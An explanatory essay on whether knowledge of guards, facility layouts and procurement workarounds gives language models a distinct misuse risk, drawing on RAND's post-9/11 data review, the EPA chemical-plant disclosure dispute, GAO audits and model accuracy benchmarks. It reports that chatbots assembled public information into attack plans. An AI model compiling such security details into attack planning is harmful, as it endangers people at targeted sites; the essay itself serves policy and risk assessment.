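# Operational Security Knowledge in Language Models: Is It a Separate Risk?

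## What is operational security knowledge?

Operational security knowledge is information about physical security arrangements, the layout of facilities, and ways around controls on buying restricted goods. Examples include the times of a night watchman's rounds and the floor plan of a railway station. It differs from technical knowledge, which is the science and engineering that make a weapon or a harmful agent work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply both. Large developers have set thresholds for how much help a model may give with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Whether operational security knowledge creates a risk of its own is a separate question. It became more pressing in November 2026, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence*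 (2026) that four popular chatbots had assembled already available information into feasible attack plans within hours.

"Operational security knowledge" is not an established term, and researchers categorize the subject differently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, puts "dual use and insurgency" knowledge under its own heading, separate from its tests on CBRN weapons and explosives. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who want to get around unjust or absurd rules, makes physical security one category of dangerous knowledge because knowing how to defeat an access control can also be used for burglary. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for models, lists procurement separately from synthesis but keeps both within chemical security. None of these categories covers guards, floor plans and purchasing together, so a result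 in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Guards, floor plans and purchases

Security arrangements are the measures that protect a place, such as guards, locks, cameras, alarms and searches at the door, and the times they operate. For example, a concert hall may open its side entrance at seven and have staff check bags there, which every ticket-holder knows. Much of this information is visible on purpose, because a camera deters only people who notice it. But usually only a few people know the staff rotas and alarm procedures.

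Layout information describes where things are in and around a facility. Examples include the fire-escape map on the back of a hotel-room door, architects' drawings, a campus map for new students and a satellite picture of a car park.

Procurement workarounds are ways around the checks a seller must make before supplying certain goods, such as asking for a licence, proof of identity or a stated purpose. For example, a teenager may know which corner shop never asks for proof of age. Knowing that a check exists, or what the application form asks for, doesn't count, because every lawful buyer needs to know that. *PropensityBench* puts the line at "illicit channels", and the taxonomy in *Blind Refusal* likewise excludes ordinary procedural knowledge, such as how to deal with a bureaucracy or when to file a form. This distinction is easy to apply to a parking permit, but harder when someone asks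 how closely anyone reads the form for a restricted chemical.

Purchasing also fits the definition a little awkwardly, because purchasing controls are rules that sellers apply rather than features of a particular place, as guards and floor plans are. But knowledge of purchasing controls, like knowledge of guards and floor plans, is not scientific and concerns a barrier that somebody put up deliberately.

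### How it differs from technical knowledge

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, people without expert training wrote attack plans under controlled conditions, and two separate panels of specialists graded them. The technical panel judged whether the steps were correct and complete. The operational panel estimated, for each phase, the chance that security forces would stop the plot and the chance that the person would manage the "operational (non-scientific) elements". Both panels then rated the plan as a whole. The study therefore treats technical and operational knowledge as different kinds of expertise, though a plan can fail for lack of either.

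Operational information is often tied to one place, goes out of date, and is hard to check from a distance. For example, the time at which a museum's guards change shift applies only to that museum and only until the rota changes, whereas the boiling point of alcohol at a given pressure is the same everywhere and does not change over time.

*Mapping the Risks*, a study of public geographic data by the research organisation RAND after the attacks of September 11, 2001, separates information for choosing a target (which one, and where it is) from information for planning an attack on it (its layout, weak points and security measures). Information for choosing a target is abundant. Information for planning an attack has to be detailed and current, and RAND judged it relatively scarce in public sources; a serious attacker would be more likely to get it by going to look at the target. RAND studied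 maps and databases long before today's chatbots, so its findings don't show how well a model handles this information. But they do suggest that the most important operational details are the least likely to be available in published text in an accurate, up-to-date form.

People tend to overlook how hard operational security knowledge is to check. A chemist who doubts a claim about a reaction can consult a textbook or repeat the work in another laboratory, but someone who doubts a claim about a locked gate has to visit the gate or find a person who has. Until then, they can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. This makes a model's answers less dependable for anyone who would misuse them. It also means that researchers cannot easily grade a model's answers about a real building without inspecting it, and they would publish sensitive information if they released the answer key.

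None of these contrasts is absolute. A building may keep its layout for fifty years while its guard rota changes weekly. Purchasing rules can cover a whole country and stay in force until the legislature amends them. Some security knowledge is also general, such as how a common type of alarm works or where hospitals tend to put their loading bays. RAND notes that part of what an attacker would need comes from engineering textbooks, or from people who understand how a particular type of industrial complex operates. Like scientific knowledge, this general knowledge applies across many places and lasts a long time, so it is probably the hardest to put in either category.

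### OPSEC and cybersecurity

"Operational security" already has another meaning, close enough to cause confusion. In military and intelligence usage, the term is normally "operations security", or OPSEC, and it means protecting information about one's own activities. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *operations security (OPSEC)* as a process for denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions. An organisation identifies its critical information, analyses threats and vulnerabilities, assesses the risks, and applies countermeasures.

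Individuals practise OPSEC too. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to online investigation from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, tells investigators to have basic operational security awareness to keep their digital trail as small as possible. Attackers also want to go unnoticed, and Gupta and colleagues list OPSEC among the elements of an attack that a study might cover. A chatbot helps with OPSEC when it explains how to keep a journalist's travel plans private, but it supplies operational security knowledge when it describes who guards the journalist's hotel.

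One party's OPSEC protects what another party wants to find out. A Department of Defense definition reproduced by NIST refers to signs that could be "pieced together to derive critical information in time to be useful" to an adversary. That definition was in print by 2015, years before ChatGPT, and it already covers both combining scattered facts and the short time for which the result is useful.

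Cybersecurity is easier to separate. *Requirements and Recommendations for a Physical Attack Characterization Framework* (McGrath, Scott and Slone, 2023), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, classifies an attack by the step that directly does the harm. If that step is physical, the attack is physical, even if the attacker first broke into a computer to get door codes. If malicious software does the harm, it is a cyber attack, even if somebody had to enter a building to install the software. Under this scheme, operational security knowledge can help with either kind of attack, but it concerns the physical side, such as which corridor leads to the server room, and not the server's password.

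### Stored knowledge, retrieval and inference

A model can arrive at an answer in different ways, which affect how current the answer is and what anyone could do to prevent it. As a harmless example, someone might ask a model which entrance to the town library has no steps.

The model may answer from stored knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights (the numbers set during training) without looking anything up. If the training data included the library's website, the model may reproduce the site's content from when the data was collected, including the location of a ramp that no longer exists.

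The model may use retrieval, which adds outside material to its input while it answers. This material could be the library's current web page, found with a search tool, or a floor plan the user uploaded. The answer can then be only as current as its source.

A model may also infer something that no single source states. For example, given a street map and a photograph of a ramp beside a red door, it might conclude that the step-free entrance is on the side street. The conclusion could be wrong if any piece of information is wrong or if the map and photograph show different places.

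Developers already test these abilities separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of accuracy tests from Google, includes closed-book questions that models answer without tools, questions they answer with a search tool, and requests they must answer from a supplied document. Every closed-book answer had to appear in Wikipedia, so the fact was very likely in the models' training data. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model that summarises documents well may be poor at recalling facts from memory, and vice versa. A finding that a model cannot name a building's entrances from memory is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could find with a browser.

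Privacy researchers make nearly the same division. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) separates the extraction of memorised training data from a model's ability to infer personal attributes from text that a user gives it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the model's role in different privacy incidents as that of a data store, an inference engine or a search engine. In one of its examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in the code of a web page. Such facts may seem trivial, but websites use them for security questions.

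That example involves aggregation, which means combining separately harmless facts into something more revealing than any one of them. The *Berkeley Protocol* calls this the mosaic effect. Researchers have paid it little attention. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from 2016 to 2025 and found that nearly half concerned the leakage of training data, while 0.2 percent concerned the use of models to gather scattered public facts. This work is about people, not buildings, so the figures apply here only by analogy, but a model gathers scattered facts about a building the same way.

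### OSINT, uplift and baseline

Much of what a model retrieves or combines would count as open-source intelligence (OSINT). *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines OSINT as intelligence derived only from publicly or commercially available information to meet a specific intelligence need. Journalists and hobbyists use the term more loosely for any findings drawn from public maps, images, records, news and social media.

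The *Berkeley Protocol* counts information as public if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes a paid database that anyone may subscribe to and a document that a government must release on request. Hacked or leaked files that someone has posted online are technically open too, though the Protocol warns that law and ethics may restrict their use. A public fact can therefore still take money, patience or skill to find, and a model might make finding it easier.

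Uplift is how much better someone does with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have used, which are called the baseline. Gupta and colleagues used the open internet, searched with a traditional search engine, as their baseline. Suppose that eight in ten visitors find the library's step-free entrance with a search engine and nine in ten find it with a chatbot. The uplift is one visitor in ten, however fluent the chatbot's directions are. If the baseline were instead standing on the pavement outside and looking for the entrance, the uplift could be zero or negative. Because people can get so much operational information by looking, the choice of baseline affects the result at least as much here as it does in chemistry.

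### Who else needs the information

Most people who ask about entrances, guards and floor plans have ordinary reasons. Emergency planners need to know which stairs a crowd will use and which gate a fire engine can get through at night. Security staff need to see their own site as an attacker would, and McGrath and colleagues list checking an existing security plan as one use for a shared catalogue of physical attacks.

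Builders need drawings before they can bid for work. In an audit, the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs many US federal buildings, accepted that terrorists might exploit unrestricted construction documents. But the inspector general also said that the public should have access to the buildings and related data, and that excessive restrictions could reduce competition for contracts. GSA's current order, *Security for Sensitive Building Information Related to Federal Buildings, Grounds, or Property* (2021), accordingly controls only some building information.

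Layouts and satellite images can be the only access that journalists and human rights investigators have to a site. The *Berkeley Protocol* explains that a state may refuse investigators entry to the place where a crime happened, or they may arrive long after the event. These users also work within ethical limits. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) puts ethical standards first among the things a protocol should contain, and its first suggested rule is that journalists do not hack.

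Disabled visitors ask some of the most detailed questions. They may need to know how wide a lift door is, how far away the car park is, where to find an entrance that staff keep locked, or whether guards will let medical equipment through. Residents want to know what the depot at the end of the road stores, how they would get out if it caught fire, and whether its cameras point at their windows. A burglar could ask any of these questions in the same words, and a model often has no other information about who is asking.

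## How much of it is already public?

A fact can be public and still take weeks to find, or mean little until someone combines it with a dozen others. US agencies were already arguing about this in the late 1990s. If most operational security knowledge were instead as easy to find as the opening hours a burglar can read on a building's website, a model that supplied it would add little beyond convenience.

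### RAND's survey of federal data

In the months after September 11, 2001, federal agencies took maps and databases off their websites quickly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and imagery for the US military and intelligence services, asked RAND whether this kind of public data would help someone plan an attack. RAND defined geospatial information broadly, to include satellite images, nautical charts and even telephone book addresses.

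The researchers first worked through a series of hypothetical attacks on different kinds of site to identify what an attacker would need. Separately, they searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, across 30 agencies, that published geospatial information. From these sources they chose 629 datasets for closer study because they looked most likely to hold something sensitive. The share of datasets useful to an attacker was therefore presumably smaller across everything the government published than in this sample.

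The team's mapping specialists first sorted the datasets on their own, then reviewed them with the colleagues who had studied the hypothetical attacks. Those colleagues graded each dataset for usefulness. A "high" grade meant that an attacker could not act without the information, and a "medium" grade meant that it might help but was not necessary. When in doubt, the graders chose the higher grade. Finally, the team checked whether the same information was available from other publishers (they sampled more than 300 outside the federal government) or by visiting the site in person.

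| RAND's judgement | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first sight | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The mapping specialists at first judged far too many of the datasets relevant. Most of these gave only a general location, which for many sites is also on a road map or in the phone book. When people who had thought about attacks looked at the same data, fewer than one in ten of the 493 datasets still seemed useful to an attacker.

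By then the agencies had withdrawn the four datasets in the third row or put them behind passwords, and the researchers had to grade two of them without seeing them. The agencies had also withdrawn 35 others, none of which the team graded above low when it considered both usefulness and availability. So about nine in ten of the withdrawals that the team identified probably did little for security.

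These results fit RAND's distinction between information for choosing a target, which is abundant, and information for planning an attack, which is scarce. Of the 36 useful datasets, more than four in five helped locate a site, but only about one in five helped with planning. The researchers made one exception to the finding that information for choosing a target is abundant, for data that would reveal weak points in a network that are not obvious or widely known.

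Scarce information may not stop an attacker, however. Someone who cannot learn enough about one place can choose another, or change the plan to suit the information available. Withholding a single dataset may therefore only change what the attacker does. To do more, a defender would have to close every other source.

RAND turned its procedure into three filters for officials who are thinking of restricting a dataset:

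- **Usefulness.** Would the information help someone to choose or locate a target, or to plan an attack?
- **Uniqueness.** Could the same person get it from another source, or by looking at the site without much risk of being caught?
- **Social benefit and cost.** Would the gain in security outweigh the loss to everyone else who uses the data?

Officials apply the filters in that order, and only information that is both useful and hard to get elsewhere reaches the third. For example, one federal web page in the study showed the position of an offshore oil platform. The page was of little use to an attacker, and the county government published a similar map. Nautical charts marked the platform too, because boats need to avoid it. A diving magazine, a geology group's photographs and a television episode all gave more detail than the government.

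The third filter is the weakest, because nobody had yet thoroughly studied the value of public access to such data. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, a short summary of the research, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) accept that officials can estimate the drawbacks of restriction only roughly, but say that officials have a responsibility to consider them anyway.

The study is a limited guide to the present because the team collected its web sources in 2002, three years before Google Earth made satellite imagery easy for anyone to browse. The grades were also rough judgements that other experts might have made differently. The most important limitation, which the researchers stated themselves, is that they left out any new and sensitive information that someone might create by combining data from different sources. They did so because of time and the terms of the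 commission.

RAND's results are slight evidence that this mattered. About 40 percent of the 70 datasets with a low or medium final grade were analytic tools, meaning websites that combine several kinds of data and let users compare sites. RAND thought these tools might help an attacker better choose a target, although a person could reproduce most of them with some simple analysis of other sources. That leaves open how much difference it makes when someone else has already done the analysis.

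### The chemical-plant dispute

The US government had faced that question a few years earlier, over a single database. The Clean Air Act requires plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Part of each plan, the off-site consequence analysis, describes how far an accidental release could spread and whom it could affect. The requirement covered more than 15,000 plants. EPA intended to publish the plans online because it believed that people who knew about nearby hazards would work with industry to reduce them. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search the collection anonymously for a target.

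EPA responded by posting the plans without the consequence analyses. But anyone could still request the electronic files under the Freedom of Information Act and post them online. In August 1999, the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act blocked such requests for at least a year. The Act also required the government to assess the risk of posting the analyses online and the safety benefits of disclosing them, and to issue a regulation by August 2000.

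The Department of Justice made the security case in April 2000 in its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity*. It concluded that the collection would offer "one-stop shopping" to terrorists choosing among the 15,000 plants, and that internet access posed the greatest risk because users would be anonymous.

The assessment of benefits drew on an older EPA programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, which publishes plants' releases of toxic chemicals. Plants that the press had labelled the worst polluters appeared to have cut their emissions significantly more than others. EPA expected the accident scenarios to create similar pressure if people could easily access them. Critics attributed the cuts mainly to economics, technical considerations and regulation, and the agency accepted that publicity was only one factor.

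When the government proposed to keep the most sensitive parts offline, several commenters replied that the information was already public. Many plants had included results in summaries that EPA had posted. Every plant had to present its findings at a public meeting or in a notice. A capable person could also calculate similar figures from published data.

In their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the Department of Justice and EPA conceded much of this but said that nobody had put the information into one complete, searchable collection. Some of the posted summaries gave all the figures and others almost none, and users could not search across them to compare plants. People could calculate the figures themselves, but doing so required "significant effort and know-how". Some of the information was available only by contacting state or local bodies, and the agencies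 argued that criminals typically avoid such personal contact.

The agencies applied the same reasoning to handwritten notes. Some commenters feared that visitors would copy out the analyses and post their notes online. They replied that notes would lack the authority of a government document, and that typing up enough of them to make a large database would take a lot of work.

Another commenter asked why, by this logic, the government did not also restrict baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities. The agencies answered that a seating capacity gives only a number of people, while the analyses described a whole affected area, and that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, could itself become a weapon. They based their answer on how dangerous the information is, not how hard it is to gather. The government evidently did not believe that every convenient collection of public facts needed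 protection.

The agencies had too little data to estimate how many deaths any of the options would prevent or cause. Accidents were already killing and injuring people, while nobody had carried out a successful attack of this kind in the United States. The agencies pointed to two recent plots that law enforcement had thwarted. They also argued that posting the analyses would raise the risk of attack immediately, whereas any improvement in plant safety would take time.

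EPA and the Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) describes their compromise to the public, which was to make the analyses available on paper. Anyone could go to one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, show photo identification, and read the analyses for up to ten plants a month, as well as those for plants that might affect the area where they lived or worked. Visitors could take notes by hand but could not make copies. EPA also set up an online service that indicates whether an accident could affect a given address, without disclosing the analysis.

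Under this arrangement, anyone willing to make the trip can read any individual analysis, but at ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000. The rule restricts bulk collection, anonymity and easy comparison.

The same limits still apply, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*. But EPA introduced an online public search tool for other information from the plans in March 2024 and removed it about a year later. Campaigners argued in the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) that restoring the tool would save lives.

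In February 2026, EPA proposed new rules in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *RMP Rulemaking Redux* that plants would no longer have to give hazard information directly to members of the public who ask for it. People would instead have to use EPA's tool, which would allow searches only by county or plant name and would have no maps. A resident could easily look up a nearby plant, but comparing plants across the country would be awkward.

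Both supporters and opponents of public disclosure have criticized the proposal. In *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomes the end of disclosure by individual plants but objects to putting the same data in a single searchable database. In *RMP Public Comment May 2026* (2026), the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative argues that communities, workers and first responders need the information to stay safe. When the EPA updated *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* in July 2026, the search tool was still offline and the agency had not finished reviewing public comments.

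### Secrets made from unclassified parts

US secrecy rules also allow for a collection being more sensitive than the items in it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets out how officials classify national security information. They can classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not, and if that new information meets the order's normal standards for classification. For example, a catering order, a coach booking and a road-closure notice might together reveal the date of an unannounced military exercise, although none of them mentions the exercise.

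The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials can use it to classify their own compilations, but not one that a journalist, a hobbyist or a chatbot user has put together from public sources. The order also states a legal principle, and provides no evidence of how often harmless items add up to something dangerous.

GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), an audit of the Department of Defense, comes closer to an answer. GAO's investigators searched for publicly accessible information about military personnel and operations. They started one search from a press release about a service member's training and found the person's date of birth and photographs of relatives. They also found training slides on a military forum, live tracking data for ships, and support groups where sailors' families shared photographs and messages. GAO calls these traces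 digital footprints, and the combined picture a digital profile.

The auditors used their findings, interviews and earlier research to write four hypothetical scenarios. In each, someone combines information to threaten a ship's operations, military capabilities, a service member's family or a senior officer. Defense officials called the scenarios realistic and plausible, and said they had seen people target service members' families during deployments. GAO also cites a 2011 case in which a military enthusiast, without an AI model, revealed details of US air operations in Libya by sharing and discussing movements on social media.

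The department was not well prepared. Three of the five senior offices that GAO examined had issued relevant policies or guidance, but these were narrow. Training materials at nine of ten military services and agencies did not consistently cover the risks, and eight of the ten had not assessed threats in all the required areas. The department agreed with eleven of GAO's twelve recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

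The audit provides good evidence that the pieces are available, but its scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate what someone might do and not how often anyone succeeds. "Publicly accessible" in the audit also includes personal data that brokers sell and stolen material on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. GAO left physical security out of its scope, so the findings concern people and movements more than guards and floor plans. Even so, gathering scattered information is the step that chatbots seem most likely to shorten, and GAO found in its 2026 tests that they could do it within hours.

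### Leaks of protected details

Some information that officials meant to protect reaches the web anyway. In 2009 the US Government Printing Office mistakenly posted a 266-page list of civilian nuclear sites and activities on its website. The United States had prepared the list for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it was marked "highly confidential", which is an agency label and not a US classification. The office removed the list after a newsletter on government secrecy drew attention to it. Officials said several departments had reviewed it beforehand to make sure it disclosed nothing of direct national security significance. Many of the sites were already well known, so much of the concern was about having them all in one document.

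In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat reported a more serious leak. US soldiers at bases in Europe that store nuclear weapons had used online flashcard services to memorise security procedures, and had left the cards open to anyone. The cards covered procedures including those for cameras, patrols and code words, and some had been visible since 2013. The cards disappeared after Bellingcat asked the military for comment, and the US Air Force said it was looking into whether the information was suitable to share this way.

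The flashcards contained the kind of current, detailed security information that RAND had found to be scarce. Two cases can't establish how common such leaks are, particularly since unreported leaks can't be counted, but they do show that planning information can reach the open web. Taking a page down may not remove the information. RAND found an earlier version of one of its four withdrawn datasets on an archive website, and a model's training data may hold further copies, which are harder to remove.

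### Which information is really public?

It is fair to say "it is all public" about the locations of prominent sites, their opening hours, their published rules, and what any passer-by can see. RAND's results support this, and the amount of free imagery and mapping has grown since. A model that repeats such facts adds little, except that a person can ask it from home without attracting the attention that a visit might. The Department of Justice was worried about that kind of anonymity in 2000.

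Some information is public but takes effort to assemble, such as comparisons of many sites, or profiles of people or movements built from scattered traces. Each fact may be close to worthless until it is collected with many others in a form that someone can search or compare. A tool that collects them could therefore change the risk without disclosing anything new.

Neither claim applies to current guard rotas, alarm procedures or the interior layout of a restricted building. Most of this information has never been public, so faster searching cannot find it. Leaks are the exception, and a model that searches well might find one sooner than a person would.

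The harder disagreement is over how much the effort of gathering information ever protected targets. The Department of Justice and EPA assumed it helped a good deal, because criminals avoid personal contact and a searchable database would help them pick the most damaging target. RAND's researchers, however, saw no compelling evidence that attackers try to choose the optimal target, and they expected determined groups to work with whatever information they could get.

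Both could be right about different people. An organised group with time and money can do without a convenient database and send someone to look at a site. The effort of research is more likely to deter someone acting alone, on impulse or without research skills, and that person has the most to gain from a model that does the research. This is plausible, but neither the chemical-plant assessments nor RAND's study measured it.

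## How does a language model come by it, and how accurate is it?

A model that does someone's research saves them effort only if its answers are right. Public tests of accuracy use harmless material, such as trivia, professional facts, web puzzles and holiday photographs. These tests measure how well models recall, search and infer in general, so they are only a proxy for how accurately the same models would describe a guarded building.

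### Stored knowledge

During pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and the developer's software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The model retains the library's address only if these adjustments make it a likelier continuation of text about the library; there is no stored entry to look up. When someone asks for the address, the model produces a likely continuation with no source attached, and the answer reads the same whether thousands of pages supported it or none did.

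Training adjusts the model thousands of times for a fact that appears on thousands of pages, but perhaps only once for a fact on a single page, because developers have often run through their data only about once.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of related pages in its training data. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training pages that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method was crude, since only about 60 percent of the 300 pages they checked by hand held anything relevant to the question, but accuracy still clearly rose with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered 25 percent of questions correctly when the count was about ten pages, and more than 55 percent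 when it was about 10,000.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every page relevant to a sample of questions. Those pages made up about 30 percent of the data. The second model did much worse on questions that many pages had supported, but the deletion made little difference on questions that few pages had supported, because the first model had barely learned those answers.

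Kandpal and colleagues expected little improvement from gathering more web text, because different collections covered much the same facts. Larger models did better, but the researchers extrapolated that a model would need a quadrillion or more parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM, to match people on rare facts. The next year, *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also less accurate on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. Even on the well-known subjects, it answered only 48 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly.

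That forecast now looks wrong, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 such facts to test whether a model gets a fact wrong because it hasn't stored it or because it can't recall it. They first gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied it. Then they asked ordinary questions about the fact, in different wordings and in both directions (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club).

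GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first, they still failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Storage rates were only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, while recall rates were often more than 25 points lower. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not produce directly.

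So if a model fails to answer a question about an obscure place, it may still have the fact in its weights and might recall it when asked a different question. But developers probably emphasize Wikipedia in training. A detail from one page of a council website doesn't get that emphasis, and the model may never have stored it.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Other tests of recall use harder questions. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut an OpenAI test from 4,326 short factual questions to 1,000, removing duplicates, questions with doubtful answers and questions that all the leading models got right. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that were correct. A few months later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered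 72.1 percent of all the questions correctly, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For someone who plans to act on an answer, a wrong one is usually worse than none, so *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) counts the two separately. The researchers' employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asked models 6,000 questions on 42 professional topics. It gave the models no search tools and told them to answer only if confident. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

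The firm has kept the test going. A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis uses the original questions, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops those that had become too easy. Simple arithmetic on the published scores gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Wrong, out of all right and wrong answers |
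|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Harder | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

The first three models were among the best available in November 2025, and about half of their definite answers were wrong. For Fable 5.2, about one in eight were wrong. This is a large improvement in a year, and it came mostly from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.2 did not have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one, rather than no definite answer, more than half the time.

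Some models are much better at declining to answer when they don't know. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4 percent of the cases where it lacked the right one. But a low figure can also mean that a model attempts very few questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest figure on the original questions, 1 percent, presumably because it declined nearly all of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models whose weights are public, consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that size matters for recall.

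### Why details about one building go wrong

A building's side entrance may appear only on the building's own website, so whether the model's training data included it can depend on one publisher. While preparing their test, Haas and colleagues dropped every question whose source pages came from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their sites, because so few other pages might contain the answer. This eliminated 30 percent of the questions they had left at that stage.

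If the model has stored nothing about the entrance, its most likely continuation describes what similar buildings have. Many public libraries have a ramp, so "there is a ramp at the side" is a reasonable guess about any of them. Such guesses are sometimes right, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot.

Buildings also change, and a model may give an outdated answer even when its training data covers the change. If forty old pages describe the front steps as the entrance and one new page reports that the entrance has moved, Kandpal's results suggest that the model will probably give the old answer, although those experiments did not test facts that change.

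Most tests of recall leave out such facts because the answer key would go out of date. Cheng and colleagues accepted only questions that name a date, such as who was president in 1995, or whose answers never change. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that do not change. Jackson and colleagues preferred recent material, but fewer than 2 percent of their questions concerned something that first became public in 2025. The scores therefore measure recall of the kind of fact least like a guard rota, and a model's accuracy on guard rotas is almost certainly lower.

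General security knowledge, such as how a common type of alarm works, appears on many pages, so a model probably recalls it about as well as textbook science.

### Retrieval

The simplest retrieval systems search once and answer from the results. An agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop with tools, can read what it found and search again.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a wheelchair user can reach the reading room of the town library. The agent finds the library's website, but the access page predates a recent renovation. It searches for the renovation and learns from a council newsletter that a new lift was installed last spring. It then finds a page about opening hours, which mentions that the reading room is now on the first floor. No single page contains the answer, so the agent combines all three into a short answer, usually with links.

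Looking up sources removes much of a model's disadvantage on rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for facts that few training pages mentioned. The search tool they tried was only slightly worse at finding rare facts than common ones.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the usual test of how well agents do this. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the test's 1,266 questions so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to check, and confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing, could not answer them. An agent has to combine fragments of evidence from several websites, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains. This makes BrowseComp the closest harmless counterpart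 to the gathering of scattered facts that worried EPA.

Agents now answer about nine in ten of these questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 91.5 percent for that model, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5, 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4 for Claude Fable 5. Using several agents at once raises scores. In a table of published results from R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 as a team. Scores also depend on the search tools. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, compared four search providers with different limits on the number of searches. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0 percent, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. The margin of error was about 2.5 points either way, so a one-point difference between leading models means little.

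The scores probably overstate the agents' ability somewhat. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers have spread through papers, leaderboards and logs, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and developers may have tuned their systems to the test. A more basic limit is that every BrowseComp question has an answer on the web that the question's writer already knew, while the answer to a question about a restricted building may not be online.

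Agents can also answer the same question differently on different days. Princeton runs a leaderboard that rates agents for consistency as well as accuracy. On GAIA, a test of general tasks for AI assistants, accuracy was 52.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79.2 percent for the later Gemini 3.5 Flash, but their consistency ratings were close, at 0.72 and 0.75.

Retrieval fails when nobody has published the information. It can also fail when the page is old, when two places share a name, or when the agent stops at the first plausible result. A link lets the user confirm that a page supports the answer, but the page may no longer match the building.

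### Inference from photographs

The best-tested kind of inference is finding where someone took a photograph. Journalists do this to check whether a picture matches its caption, and several groups have tested whether models can help.

Bellingcat, the group that found the leaked flashcards, ran 500 such tests in June 2025. It used 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, taken in cities and remote countryside on every continent, only some of which showed signs or distinctive buildings. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, beat most of the other models.

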